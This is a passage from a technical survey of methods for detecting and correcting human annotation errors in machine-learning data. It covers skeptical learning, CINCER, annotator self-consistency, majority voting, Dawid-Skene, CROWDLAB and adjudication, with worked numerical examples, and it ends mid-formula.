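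Replacing an annotator's first answer with a second helps only if there was already reason to doubt the first, so the improvement depends entirely on the flags. If the annotator repeated all 1,000 comparisons and the developer kept the second answers, about 89 slips would disappear and about 89 correct labels would become new slips, because the second answers are no more accurate than the first.

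On matters of taste, an annotator who changes their answer may have a weak preference or none. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who chooses response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a developer can measure and train on, for instance with a softened label. Someone with no opinion also changes their answers, but those answers contain no preference to learn. Two answers are rarely enough to distinguish these cases, but the content being judged helps. Someone who wavers over a political question probably has mixed feelings, while someone who wavers over a stock greeting probably has no opinion.

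### Skeptical learning

*Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge* (Zeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents the original version of skeptical learning, in which a system asks people to reconsider labels as they give them. The test case was a phone app that recorded sensor data from university students and asked them every half hour where they were, what they were doing and with whom. A classifier learned to predict the answers from the sensor data, and when a student's answer contradicted a confident prediction, the system asked again. This second question is called a challenge.

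Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Skeptical Learning*, describe the final version of the algorithm, which has three stages:

1. Training. The system asks for every label, accepts all of them and trains the classifier.
2. Refinement. The system still asks for every label, but now challenges an answer if it trusts its own prediction enough.
3. Regime. The system stops asking about everything. It asks only when its confidence in a prediction is low, and it shows the predicted label in the question. It can still challenge the answer.

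To decide on a challenge, the system compares its confidence in the prediction with its confidence in the annotator:

confidence in the prediction = recent accuracy on that label × classifier's score

challenge if confidence in the prediction > θ × confidence in the annotator

Confidence in the annotator starts at 1, and the classifier's accuracy starts at 0. The system then updates both from recent answers, separately for each label. Suppose θ is 0.5, the classifier has been right in 60% of its recent predictions of "university", and it now gives that label a score of 0.7. Its confidence is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For an annotator with full confidence, the threshold is 0.5, so the system doesn't ask again. If confidence in the annotator has dropped to 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, which is below 0.42, so the system asks again.

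The same θ also determines when the stages end. Training ends once the system would have challenged more than a share θ of the labels so far. Refinement ends once fewer than a share θ of the predictions have a confidence of θ or less.

Before it challenges a student, the system checks that the student's label and the classifier's prediction conflict. It uses a hierarchy of concepts in which a bus is a kind of vehicle, so "bus" and "vehicle" are compatible, and it keeps the more general of the two. If the student answered "on foot" and the classifier predicted "train", the system compares the labels at the level where they diverge, which is "on foot" against "in a vehicle".

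The student can keep the original label, accept the prediction or give a third answer. Zhang, Zeni and colleagues expect many people to choose a broader label because they don't remember exactly. The system treats any reply as the truth, even if it only repeats the first answer. The system then updates both confidence values, and retrains the classifier if the reply contradicts the prediction.

This rule rewards annotators for standing by their answers, even wrong ones. When a student admits a slip, the system lowers its confidence in them and challenges them more readily. If a student misunderstands a category and defends the wrong label every time, the system keeps full confidence in them and lowers its confidence in the classifier, even though the classifier was right. The system's confidence in an annotator therefore measures how often they stand by their answers, which equals their accuracy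 only if all their errors are slips. The designers accept this because they assume a cooperative user.

Zeni and colleagues report that mistakes were pervasive among the students, that the students' behaviour varied too much for a single solution, and that skeptical learning performed substantially better. Zhang, Zeni and colleagues also found far more unreliable labels than they had expected, and got better predictions than they did from an algorithm that merely tolerates noise. In the 2019 evaluation, the students gave the first answers, but a program answered the challenges, using GPS data to work out each person's location and always replying correctly. The improvement therefore shows how much a model gains if people tell the truth when challenged, but not how often they do.

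### A version without stages

Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes*, redesigned the method because the original could fail badly. The original's classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and random forests tend to be overconfident about cases unlike their training data. An overconfident system doesn't ask about a place the user has never visited before, so it never learns that place, and it may keep challenging a user who is right. The fixed stages make this worse, because people start visiting new places long after the training stage ends.

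The redesign uses Gaussian processes. For each possible label, this kind of model computes a mean score μ together with an uncertainty σ, which grows with the distance from earlier examples. Two formulas then take the place of the stages:

probability of asking for a label = 1 − Φ(μ/σ)

probability of challenging the answer = Φ(δ/σ)

Here μ is the score of the predicted label, δ is its lead over the label the annotator gave, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 2 into about 98%. If the prediction leads by 0.5 and σ is 0.25, the system challenges the annotator about 98% of the time. With the same lead and a σ of 1, it does so 69% of the time. It never challenges an answer that matches the prediction. The predicted label has the highest score of all known labels, so δ can't be negative if the annotator's label is also known. The system therefore challenges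 a disagreement between two known labels at least half the time, however little the model has learned.

The researchers first tested the system on 100 artificial data points in six classes. A simulated annotator gave a wrong label 10% of the time in one condition and 40% in the other. Unlike the program used in 2019, this annotator could also answer a challenge wrongly, at the same rate. The points arrived either in random order or one class after another. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines the precision and recall of the model's predictions.

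With 10% noise and random order, the original random forest did about 5% better. It failed in every other condition. When the researchers tuned it to reach the same F1 as the new system, it needed labels for nearly every point. When they limited it to the same number of questions, it became overconfident and stopped requesting labels, and its results were worst when the classes arrived one after another. The new system always beat a version that never challenged an answer, but it used 10 to 20 more questions. It did nearly as well as a version that challenged every answer, with fewer challenges.

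The second test used two weeks of phone data from 72 people in the 2019 study. The task was to predict whether a person was at home, at the university or elsewhere. A program took the true location from the GPS data, defining home as the place labelled "home" where the person spent most nights. The random forest stopped improving after about 70 rounds, while the new system improved until about round 200 with only about 15 challenges.

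The first test simulated only slips, even at 40% noise. When the system challenged a wrong label, the annotator's new answer was right 60% of the time, whereas an annotator with a persistent error would have repeated it. The system also never questions the reply to a challenge. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues justify this by saying that most errors in their applications come from momentary inattention.

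### Showing the annotator a conflicting example

Both systems check only new labels. An error that enters during the first days, before the model has learned enough to detect it, stays in the training data permanently and can lead the model to accept similar errors later. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a method called CINCER. When a new label looks suspicious, CINCER also shows the annotator an earlier example that supports the suspicion, and the annotator can correct either label or both.

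Suppose an annotator labels a handwritten digit as a 7 and the classifier predicts a 1. CINCER shows the annotator an earlier digit labeled 1. If that digit is a clear 1 and looks like the new one, the annotator will probably see that the new label is wrong. If the earlier digit is obviously a 7, the old label is wrong, and correcting it removes the reason to suspect the new one.

CINCER flags a label when its margin (the gap between the probabilities of the predicted and the recorded class) exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 in the experiments. It then looks for the earlier example that contributes most to the doubt. Ideally, this is the example k that maximises

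P(new label, model trained without k) − P(new label, model trained with k)

Calculating this exactly would mean retraining the model once for every earlier example. CINCER estimates it with influence functions, which use the gradient of each example, the direction in which that example pulls the model's parameters during training:

influence of k = −g(new)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(k)

The value is high when the new example and example k change the model in opposite directions. The Fisher information matrix F weights the parameters by how strongly the model's predictions depend on them. Influence functions normally use a matrix of second derivatives instead, but this gave unstable rankings on noisy data. Teso and colleagues restricted F to the network's last layer to keep the calculation fast. They considered only earlier examples with the label that the classifier predicts for the new one, so that the annotator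 can see how the earlier example supports the suspicion.

They tested CINCER on five datasets: personal incomes, breast tumours, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They changed 20% of the training labels at random. Each model started with 100 examples, or 500 for the newsgroup posts, and 20% of these were also mislabelled. One competing method asked only about the new label, as in skeptical learning. Another found the conflicting example the same way CINCER does, but deleted it when the new label turned out to be right.

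CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more examples than these alternatives, and its models reached higher F1 scores. It found around 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods, and only about 5% of its questions involved no wrong label. It corrected about two new labels for every old one. The number of questions was small, ranging from 21 on the tumour data to 58 on the newsgroup posts. Showing the most similar earlier example instead of the most influential one always gave a lower F1, even on the income data, where both versions cleaned the same number of labels.

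These errors were artificial and random, which is the easiest kind to find. Persistent errors might turn CINCER's main strength into a weakness. An annotator who believes that digits with a short top stroke are always 7s will, when shown the pair, keep the wrong new label and change the old one, which was right. One misunderstanding then leaves two labels wrong. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors need more work, and suggest showing several earlier examples at once, since whole groups of them may be wrong.

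### A trial with real replies

*Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso et al., 2025) was the first study to let users answer the challenges themselves. Students at the University of Trento ran the app on their own phones for four weeks. In the first week, they reported their location every 30 minutes and the system accepted every answer. In the next two weeks, they kept reporting, and the Gaussian-process system saved its challenges during the day and sent them all at 7 pm. In the last week, the students received only a list of predicted locations each evening and picked out the wrong ones.

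The researchers chose the evening batch so that challenges wouldn't interrupt the students all day. In this task, the delay is a drawback because a student asked in the evening about a half hour that morning has to rely on memory. The researchers call their results preliminary. They see potential for less effort and better data, but found it hard to balance the two.

The form of the questions probably made the system look more accurate than it was. Each challenge named a time and the predicted location and asked whether it was correct. Answering "yes" finished the question, while "no" led to a second one about where the student had been. Students received €30 if they completed at least 75% of the questions, which rewarded them for answering but not for answering carefully. In the last week, any prediction that a student didn't mark counted as correct, so errors that students missed while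 skimming the list raised the system's measured accuracy.

### How consistent annotators of language models are

Annotators who are asked again about language model responses can reread both of them, so a repeat judgment doesn't depend on memory as a repeat location report does. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden.

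| First answer | Same response preferred after three days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the other 24 answers were "about the same" rather than reversals. These count as changes because every comparison in the table began with a preference. If we ignore ties, a person who has a fixed preference on every pair but records the wrong one 20% of the time would be consistent 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 15% for the strong preferences and about 29% for the slight ones.

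With 75 comparisons, the true consistency could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%, and the range is wider still because the answers come from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, but it is plausible, and the researchers acted on it by testing their models only on pairs where the annotator had called one response much better.

Ghafouri and colleagues had no planned repeats, so they searched two existing datasets for similar items that the same annotator had rated. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs with nearly identical prompts. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these pairs, or 20%, but the share for the median annotator was 56%. This could happen if a few annotators had many such pairs and rated them consistently. The researchers matched items by their prompts, so some of the gaps may also reflect real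 differences between the replies.

The 44 exact repeats described earlier all come from these 136 inconsistent pairs, so they can't show how often inconsistency occurs. The two ratings in each repeat differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90, although the prompt, reply and model were identical.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests that the same people had rated, which gave 673 pairs of ratings from 100 annotators. The two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 36% of these pairs. In four of the seven request pairs, however, one request really was more harmful than the other, so this figure is weak evidence about consistency. The other three request pairs asked for the same thing in different words. For those, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by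 more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency when the categories are open to interpretation. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between versions (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had designed the categories, so unfamiliarity can't explain the low agreement. In two of the myths, the expert tended to assign much the same sequence of functions each time but start them one step earlier or later. Nothing in the text settles where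 a "negotiation" begins, so these changes are neither slips nor persistent errors. The study covers one person and an unusual task, so the numbers don't apply to preference data.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

A developer who has measured self-consistency may want to drop the annotators who score badly. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests, because the inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and inconsistency correlated with harm ratings at −0.65. Dropping the inconsistent annotators therefore raises the average rating. If their inconsistency were only random noise around the same opinion, dropping them would make the averages more precise without shifting them in one direction.

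An annotator who changes a verdict when asked again hasn't necessarily corrected it. Consistent annotators may be stricter because they read more carefully, or because it is easy to be consistent when calling nearly everything harmful. Someone who rates every request at 95 is perfectly consistent. Annotators who weigh each case will use the middle of the scale more often, where ratings have more room to move. If either of these effects explains the strictness, rather than careful reading, filtering for consistency would replace a mixed panel with a strict one.

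Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way improves a reward model, and that the effect is strongest when few people rate each item. They also leave open how common such inconsistency is in the datasets that developers use most, which rarely contain the repeated ratings needed to measure it. They argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were steady on clear cases.

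They also tested whether demographic, political or psychological traits predicted inconsistency, which would let a developer screen annotators in advance. These traits explained almost none of it, though small effects remain possible. For now, the only way to learn whether an annotator is consistent is to repeat some items.

### When a consistent annotator is wrong

Suppose two annotators judge comparisons that each have a correct answer. The first misunderstands one type of item, which makes up 20% of the work, and gets everything else right. The second understands every item but makes mistakes at random 10% of the time. When asked again, the first always repeats their answer, while the second repeats theirs 82% of the time. A developer who keeps the more consistent annotator would choose the one with 80% accuracy over the one with 90%.

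Loose instructions can produce the same pattern, as with the earlier annotators who read "helpful" in different ways, and Ghafouri and colleagues stress that no consistency check can detect this. A consistency check also can't show whether someone who always chooses the longer response really prefers it or is avoiding reading, because both give stable answers.

Very high consistency can be a warning sign. Shvets found that three families of language models labelled the myths far more consistently than the expert did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85 for the functions, and suggests that suspiciously stable human labels may come from a chatbot. The models repeated the task almost at once, while the expert waited weeks or months, so she treats the difference in overall consistency as only a rough indication. She relies more on the gap between consistency on boundaries and on functions, which was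 large for the expert in all three myths but varied for the models. The study had only one human reader, so this is not yet a usable check.

### Designing the second question

A repeat measures consistency only if the annotator judges the item afresh. They may remember their first answer if the repeat comes too soon, or have forgotten the facts or changed their opinion for good reasons if it comes too late. The right delay depends on the task. A person reporting their location should be asked again within hours. An annotator comparing two texts has everything they need on the screen, so the repeat can wait a few days, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. That gap makes individual answers harder to remember but leaves little time for tastes to change.

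The first answer should stay hidden. An annotator who sees it can confirm it without reading the item, and has a reason to do so if changing it looks like admitting a mistake. A rule like that of skeptical learning gives annotators this reason, because it lowers the system's confidence in them when they change their answers. Mixing the repeats into new work also helps because, as in a random audit, it hides which items are under suspicion.

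Swapping the order of the two responses can reveal that an annotator favors one position, which repeating the item unchanged would hide. Someone who always clicks on the left response is 100% consistent if the order stays the same, but 0% consistent after a swap, because they pick the other response every time. Someone who clicks at random is about 50% consistent either way. A single changed answer after a swap could be due to position or a slip, so the developer has to look at the pattern over many items.

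The hardest choice is whether to show the annotator the machine's suggestion. Showing it could correct errors that repeating the question neutrally can't. If the annotator has misunderstood a fact, the suggestion, or a conflicting example as in CINCER, gives them a reason to reconsider. But it may also lead people away from correct answers, which psychologists call anchoring. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of research in which people base their answers on whatever the question makes prominent, and a suggested label is very prominent.

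The experiments on skeptical learning provide little evidence about this danger. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues simulated an annotator who never gave up a correct label when challenged, so wrong suggestions could do no damage. The trial in Trento involved real people, but every challenge named the predicted location, so there was no neutral question for comparison.

Whether showing annotators the suggestion helps depends on how many of the flagged labels are wrong. Suppose that annotators who see the suggestion accept it for 90% of their wrong labels and 40% of their correct ones. If 50 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, they correct 45 and spoil 20, a net gain of 25, compared with 16 for the neutral repeat in the table at the start of this section. If only 25 are wrong, they correct about 22 and spoil 30, which leaves the batch worse than before. The neutral repeat would still correct about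 3 more labels than it spoiled.

Anchoring also distorts the measured precision of the flags. In the first of these cases, the annotators accept 65 of the 100 suggestions, so the developer would conclude that 65% of the flags are correct when only 50% are. The developer might then let the system challenge more labels, and the additional flags would be wrong more often.

A developer can get most of the benefit of both methods by asking in two steps. The annotator first labels the item again without a hint, which catches most slips. The system shows its suggestion only if they give the same answer again. Ideally, it also shows a conflicting example and asks for a reason. The developer records the two replies separately. An answer that changes only after the hint may reflect a corrected misunderstanding or anchoring. The developer could measure how often annotators simply give in by occasionally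 showing them a suggestion known to be wrong.

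## Asking other annotators

An annotator who misunderstands a type of item will repeat the error however often they are asked, but another annotator may not share the misunderstanding. The earlier batch of 100 flagged labels had 50 correct labels, 25 slips and 25 persistent errors. A new annotator who is right 80% of the time, and who errs independently of the first, disagrees with 50 of the labels. Of these 50, 40 are wrong, including 20 of the persistent errors. When asked again, the original annotator changed only 28 answers and repeated every persistent error.

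The new annotator also confirms 10 wrong labels and disputes 10 correct ones. A developer who replaces the old labels with the new answers still has 20 errors in the batch. To remove more of them, the developer has to ask several people and combine their answers.

### Majority voting

Suppose three annotators answer a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and they err independently. The majority is then right with probability

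p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For p = 0.8 this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. If the first two annotators agree, which happens 68% of the time, the third can't change the result. A developer who asks a third person only after a disagreement gets the same accuracy with an average of 2.32 labels per item.

| Accuracy of one annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five | Labels per item if the developer stops once two agree |
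|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 2.18 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 2.32 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 2.48 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 2.48 |

For the flagged batch, about 232 new labels would leave about 10 errors. The original labels shouldn't count as votes, because only half are right and they carry no information. The estimate of 10 errors is optimistic, since flagged items are often harder than average and new annotators may also do worse on them.

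When annotators are right less than 50% of the time on an item, voting makes the label less accurate. This can happen when the wrong answer is more convincing, as with a fluent proof that has a hidden gap. If only 40% of annotators spot the gap, a majority vote among five is right less often than a single annotator.

Voting also fails when annotators share a mistake. In the running example of 1,000 comparisons, suppose that everyone misjudges the same 100 and independently misjudges one in nine of the others. Each annotator is still 80% accurate, but a vote of three leaves about 131 errors, instead of the 104 expected if all errors were independent. More votes can remove the other errors but not the 100 shared ones. Because annotators agree unanimously on those 100, their labels also look among the most reliable in the set.

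### When to stop asking

If annotators are 80% accurate and err independently, two matching answers are right 94% of the time. A 2–1 verdict is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single answer, because two opposing votes cancel out. Accuracy depends on the size of the lead, so a developer can keep asking until one answer leads by two votes, which takes 2.94 labels on average and gives 94.1% accuracy. A majority of five is about equally accurate but takes 3.63 labels on average, even if the developer stops as soon as three agree.

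These calculations assume that the developer knows how accurate the annotators are. Didwania, Nair and Hemachandra (2022), in *Unsupervised Crowdsourcing with Accuracy and Cost Guarantees*, worked out the minimum number of labels with and without that knowledge. For questions with two answers and a permitted error rate of 5%, their formulas give these lower limits on the average number of labels per item:

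| Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy known | Accuracy unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 11 |
| 70% | 6.3 | 26 |
| 60% | 26 | 105 |

Guaranteeing a result takes at least four times as many labels when the annotators' accuracy is unknown. Didwania and colleagues propose a stopping rule that assumes only that annotators do better than chance, but it requires nine labels even when they all agree. In their simulations, the rule met the 95% target. Two versions that used estimated accuracies were more accurate with the same number of labels or fewer, but had no guarantee. It is therefore worth finding out how accurate annotators are, for instance with gold questions or from the pattern of their agreements.

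### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene published the standard method for this in 1979. It estimates the right answers and the annotators' error patterns together, without any trusted data. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, restate its central formula:

P(true class is k) ∝ share of class k × P(label 1 | k) × P(label 2 | k) × …

Each factor after the class share is the probability that a particular annotator gives the label they gave when the true class is k. The method has three steps:

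1. Estimate the answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these answers, and work out how often the annotator gives each label for each true class.
3. Use these error patterns to estimate the answers again with the formula. Return to step 2 and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose annotators X, Y and Z label 20 messages as safe or unsafe:

| Messages | X | Y | Z | Majority | Dawid and Skene |
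|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 3 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |

The majority vote makes 12 messages safe and 8 unsafe. Measured against it, X finds all 8 unsafe messages but raises 2 false alarms among the 12 safe ones. Y and Z raise no false alarms, but each misses 3 of the 8 unsafe messages. The formula then gives these values for the two messages in the last row:

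safe: 0.6 × 2/12 × 1 × 1 = 0.100

unsafe: 0.4 × 1 × 3/8 × 3/8 = 0.056

The probability that these messages are unsafe is therefore 0.056 / 0.156, or 36%. In the next round, each of them counts as 36% of an unsafe message, so Y and Z appear to miss more unsafe messages and X appears more reliable. The probability rises to 55%, 67% and 76% in successive rounds, and eventually approaches 100%. Contrary to the majority vote, the final estimates are that X made no errors and that Y and Z each missed half of the 10 unsafe messages.

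That conclusion fits the data well. If two people independently miss half of the unsafe messages, all four combinations of their labels should be about equally common, and here they occur 2, 3, 3 and 2 times. The final certainty is too high, though, because the method treats error rates estimated from a few messages as exact.

Agreement can reveal accuracy because two accurate annotators agree more often than two inaccurate ones. For questions with two answers and annotators who are equally accurate on both, Didwania and colleagues use a formula that can be written as

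(2c₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

where c₁ is the accuracy of annotator 1 and a₁₂ is how often annotators 1 and 2 agree. If the three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.64 and annotator 1 is 90% accurate. An accuracy of 10% would fit equally well, since the agreements stay the same if everyone is wrong as often as they were right. The method therefore has to assume that annotators are mostly better than chance. It also needs at least three of them.

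The formula fails badly when annotators' errors aren't independent. Suppose annotator 1 works alone and is right 90% of the time, while annotators 2 and 3 both paste in answers from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. Annotators 2 and 3 always agree with each other, and each agrees with annotator 1 on 66% of the items. The formula then estimates their accuracy at 100% and annotator 1's at 66%.

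Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that all items are equally difficult. GLAD, a later extension, estimates a difficulty for each item and a skill for each annotator. The original method needs many labels from each annotator because it estimates many error rates per person (90 independent ones for a task with ten classes). GLAD estimates only one skill value per person, but both methods become unreliable when items have few labels. Preference datasets often have many annotators and only a few labels per item. About 1,000 people worked on *HelpSteer2*, and any two of them rarely rated the same items.

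### Adding a classifier to the vote

If an item has only one label, the votes can't show whether it is wrong, but a classifier trained on similar items may. CROWDLAB, the method that Goh and colleagues introduced, treats the classifier as an additional voter and averages its prediction with the annotators' labels:

P(class) = (w_M × classifier's probability + Σ w_j × annotator j's probability) / (w_M + Σ w_j)

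The classifier must not have trained on the item in question. An annotator's label becomes a probability too. If annotators match the majority 90% of the time on items with several labels, the class an annotator chose gets 0.9 and the other classes share the remaining 0.1. The weights w depend on how far each voter beats a baseline that always names the most common class:

w_j = 1 − (1 − agreement with other annotators) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

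The classifier's weight has the same form, but uses the classifier's accuracy against the majority label instead of the agreement. CROWDLAB then multiplies this weight by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

Suppose the classifier has a weight of 0.9 and each annotator a weight of 0.5. One annotator labelled a message unsafe, which counts as a 0.9 probability of "unsafe", while the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.1. The combined probability is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 1.4 = 0.39, so CROWDLAB changes the label to safe. If three annotators had all said "unsafe", the combined probability would be 0.60. CROWDLAB would then keep the label but still mark it for re-checking because of its low score.

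#### Tests on photographs

Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on three versions of CIFAR-10H, the collection of small photographs that Bernhardt and colleagues also used. For the hardest version, they added annotators from the least accurate upwards until every photograph had at least one label, which took 511 annotators. A second version has one to five labels per photograph, and the complete collection has about 50. In each version, the methods ranked the majority labels by how likely they were to be wrong. The table shows how many times more errors the 500 most suspicious labels contained than 500 random ones would. The classifier was the weaker of the two tested, and was 87.9% accurate on the hardest version, compared with 90.9% for the average annotator.

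| Ranking method | Hardest version | 1–5 labels | About 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators who agree | 4.7 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Dawid and Skene | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.8 |
| GLAD | 10.0 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| Classifier alone | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Bernhardt and colleagues' priority score | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| CROWDLAB | 11.8 | 13.8 | 18.4 |

About 4% of the majority labels in the hardest version were wrong. Based on the figures, the 500 labels CROWDLAB selected included about 243 errors, compared with 97 for a ranking by agreement alone. With 50 labels per photograph, ranking by agreement did almost as well as CROWDLAB, so the classifier helps mainly when each photograph has few labels.

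CROWDLAB wasn't the best method in every comparison. In the hardest version, the classifier alone found slightly more errors than CROWDLAB among the 100 most suspicious labels. In the complete collection, GLAD found more than twice as many errors among the top 10 as CROWDLAB did with the weaker classifier. Giving all annotators the same weight hardly changed the results, and balancing the classifier against the number of votes mattered more. A developer who has too little data to rate each annotator can therefore weight them equally without much loss.

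The researchers work for Cleanlab, the company that publishes the software. All three tests use photographs with a known correct answer, so they don't measure how CROWDLAB performs on preference comparisons, where even a good reward model's predictions differ from many sincere choices. A classifier trained on majority labels will also learn any mistake that most annotators share, and its predictions will then add weight to that mistake.

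### More annotators after a disagreement

Some developers of preference datasets use a simpler rule and add annotators only when the first few disagree. For *HelpSteer2*, three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth of them needed the extra two. The researchers kept the three closest ratings for each response, then dropped about 10% of the responses because those ratings still differed by more than 2 points. In total, they and their contractor excluded about half of the ratings they had collected.

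Wang and colleagues used a similar protocol for comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference and averaged the three closest answers. They published pairs that averaged to a tie but did not train reward models on them. They attribute wide disagreement either to the task being too subjective or to some annotators missing something important. They discard the item in both cases, although a careful re-check could make it usable in the second case.

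Selecting the closest answers can also make random answers look like agreement. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two options, at least three will always choose the same one. A developer who keeps only three matching answers will see a unanimous verdict on every item.

More labels do not always settle a disagreement. For *Calpric*, Qiu, Lie and Austin (2023) paid crowd workers to label passages from the privacy policies of Android apps, for example by whether an app shares contact details. Five workers labelled each passage, and the researchers accepted a label if at least four agreed, which happened for about 73% of passages. They then sent 100 rejected passages back for up to two more rounds of five labels, still requiring 80% agreement. Two passages passed after the second round and one after the third. At five labels per passage per round, the extra rounds took about 990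 labels and yielded three usable passages.

The researchers suspect that many of the rejected passages are inherently ambiguous, and found that rejected passages were about 15% longer than accepted ones. The rule also makes acceptance unlikely. After a 3–2 split, all five new workers must side with the majority for the passage to reach 8 out of 10. If 70% of workers read a passage one way, more labels will bring the agreement closer to 70%, not up to 80%. A rule that required a lead of several votes would eventually settle such a passage, but on an ambiguous text the winning answer may just be the more popular reading.

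Qiu and colleagues also tested how many labels should have to match, using 1,600 passages with five labels each. The trained model was slightly more accurate when they required four matching labels than when they required three or five. They suggest that three lets in too many errors and five leaves too little data. Agreement also rose with pay, from 31.9% when workers earned less than $1 an hour to 76.0% at $5.20, but it was only 77.0% at $13. A developer who sees low agreement should therefore check the pay before buying more labels per item.

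#### Where the next label should go

Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, reconsider after every answer how many labels each item should get. In their example, one item has two positive labels, another has one positive and one negative, a third has a single positive label, and the budget allows one more label. Another label can't help the item with two positive labels, because its majority would stay positive. The choice between the other two depends on how divided annotators are about each, which nobody knows yet.

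The researchers therefore start from a probability distribution over the share of annotators who would call an item positive, and update it with each label. If every share is equally likely at the start, the method gives these values:

| Labels so far | Chance that the current verdict is right | Chance if the next label helps | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positive | 87.5% | 93.8% | 6.3 points |
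| 1 positive, 1 negative | 50% | 68.8% | 18.8 points |
| 1 positive | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |

Their policy buys the label with the largest possible gain, so the tied item comes first. But the possible gain from breaking a tie shrinks as the number of labels on each side grows. At 4–4 it is 12.3 points, slightly less than for an item with a single label, so the policy switches to another item. Chen and colleagues argue that a developer with a limited budget should set very ambiguous items aside, because the same money settles more of the easier ones. They report better labels than earlier policies produced on the same budget, on both simulated and real data. Their basic model attributes all errors to the ambiguity of the items and assumes that the majority is right, so it can't correct a mistake that most annotators share either.

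### Adjudication

A developer can also use adjudication, in which one person, usually someone more experienced, settles each disagreement instead of more annotators voting on it. In the running example, two annotators who are each 80% accurate disagree on 320 comparisons, which go to the adjudicator. An adjudicator who is always right raises the accuracy of the whole set to 96%, and one who is right 90% of the time raises it to 92.8%. A third ordinary vote would give 89.6%. None of these options corrects the 40 comparisons that both annotators got wrong.

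An adjudicator can also consider annotators' reasons, which a vote leaves out. Wang and colleagues had annotators justify each choice in one or two sentences. If one annotator notes that a program crashes on empty input and two others praise its clear comments, an adjudicator can run the program and, if it crashes, side with the minority. To avoid anchoring, the adjudicator should judge the item before reading the others' reasons.

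Adjudication turns a disagreement into a single answer, so the developer should store the original answers too. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when an AI assistant should apply a user's remembered preferences, reports its annotators' independent judgements from before adjudication. The two annotators agreed on whether a preference applied in 99.25% of 400 situations, but they chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0%. At least one annotator found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, and both did in only 20 of these. A dataset with only the final answers would not show how much harder it was to judge the replies.

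### Minority views

The main objection to voting is that it erases legitimate minority views. Suppose again that 70% of annotators prefer a detailed answer and 30% a short one. If five annotators vote on each such question, the detailed answer wins 84% of the time. The combined labels make the preference for detail look stronger than it is, and as votes are added, the minority eventually disappears altogether. Dawid and Skene's method can do further damage because it counts each vote for the short answer as an error. This lowers the estimated accuracy of the people who cast those votes, and the method may then give their labels less weight on factual questions too.

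Discarding disputed items doesn't solve the problem. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared pairs of images for aesthetic quality. All five agreed on 42.4% of the pairs, and at least four agreed on 65.6%. A rule like Calpric's would discard the other third, and the remaining pairs would make it look as if people largely share the same taste.

Vembu and Zilles (2016), in *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels*, keep disputed items but give them less weight in training:

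weight = 1 / (1 + e^(αd))

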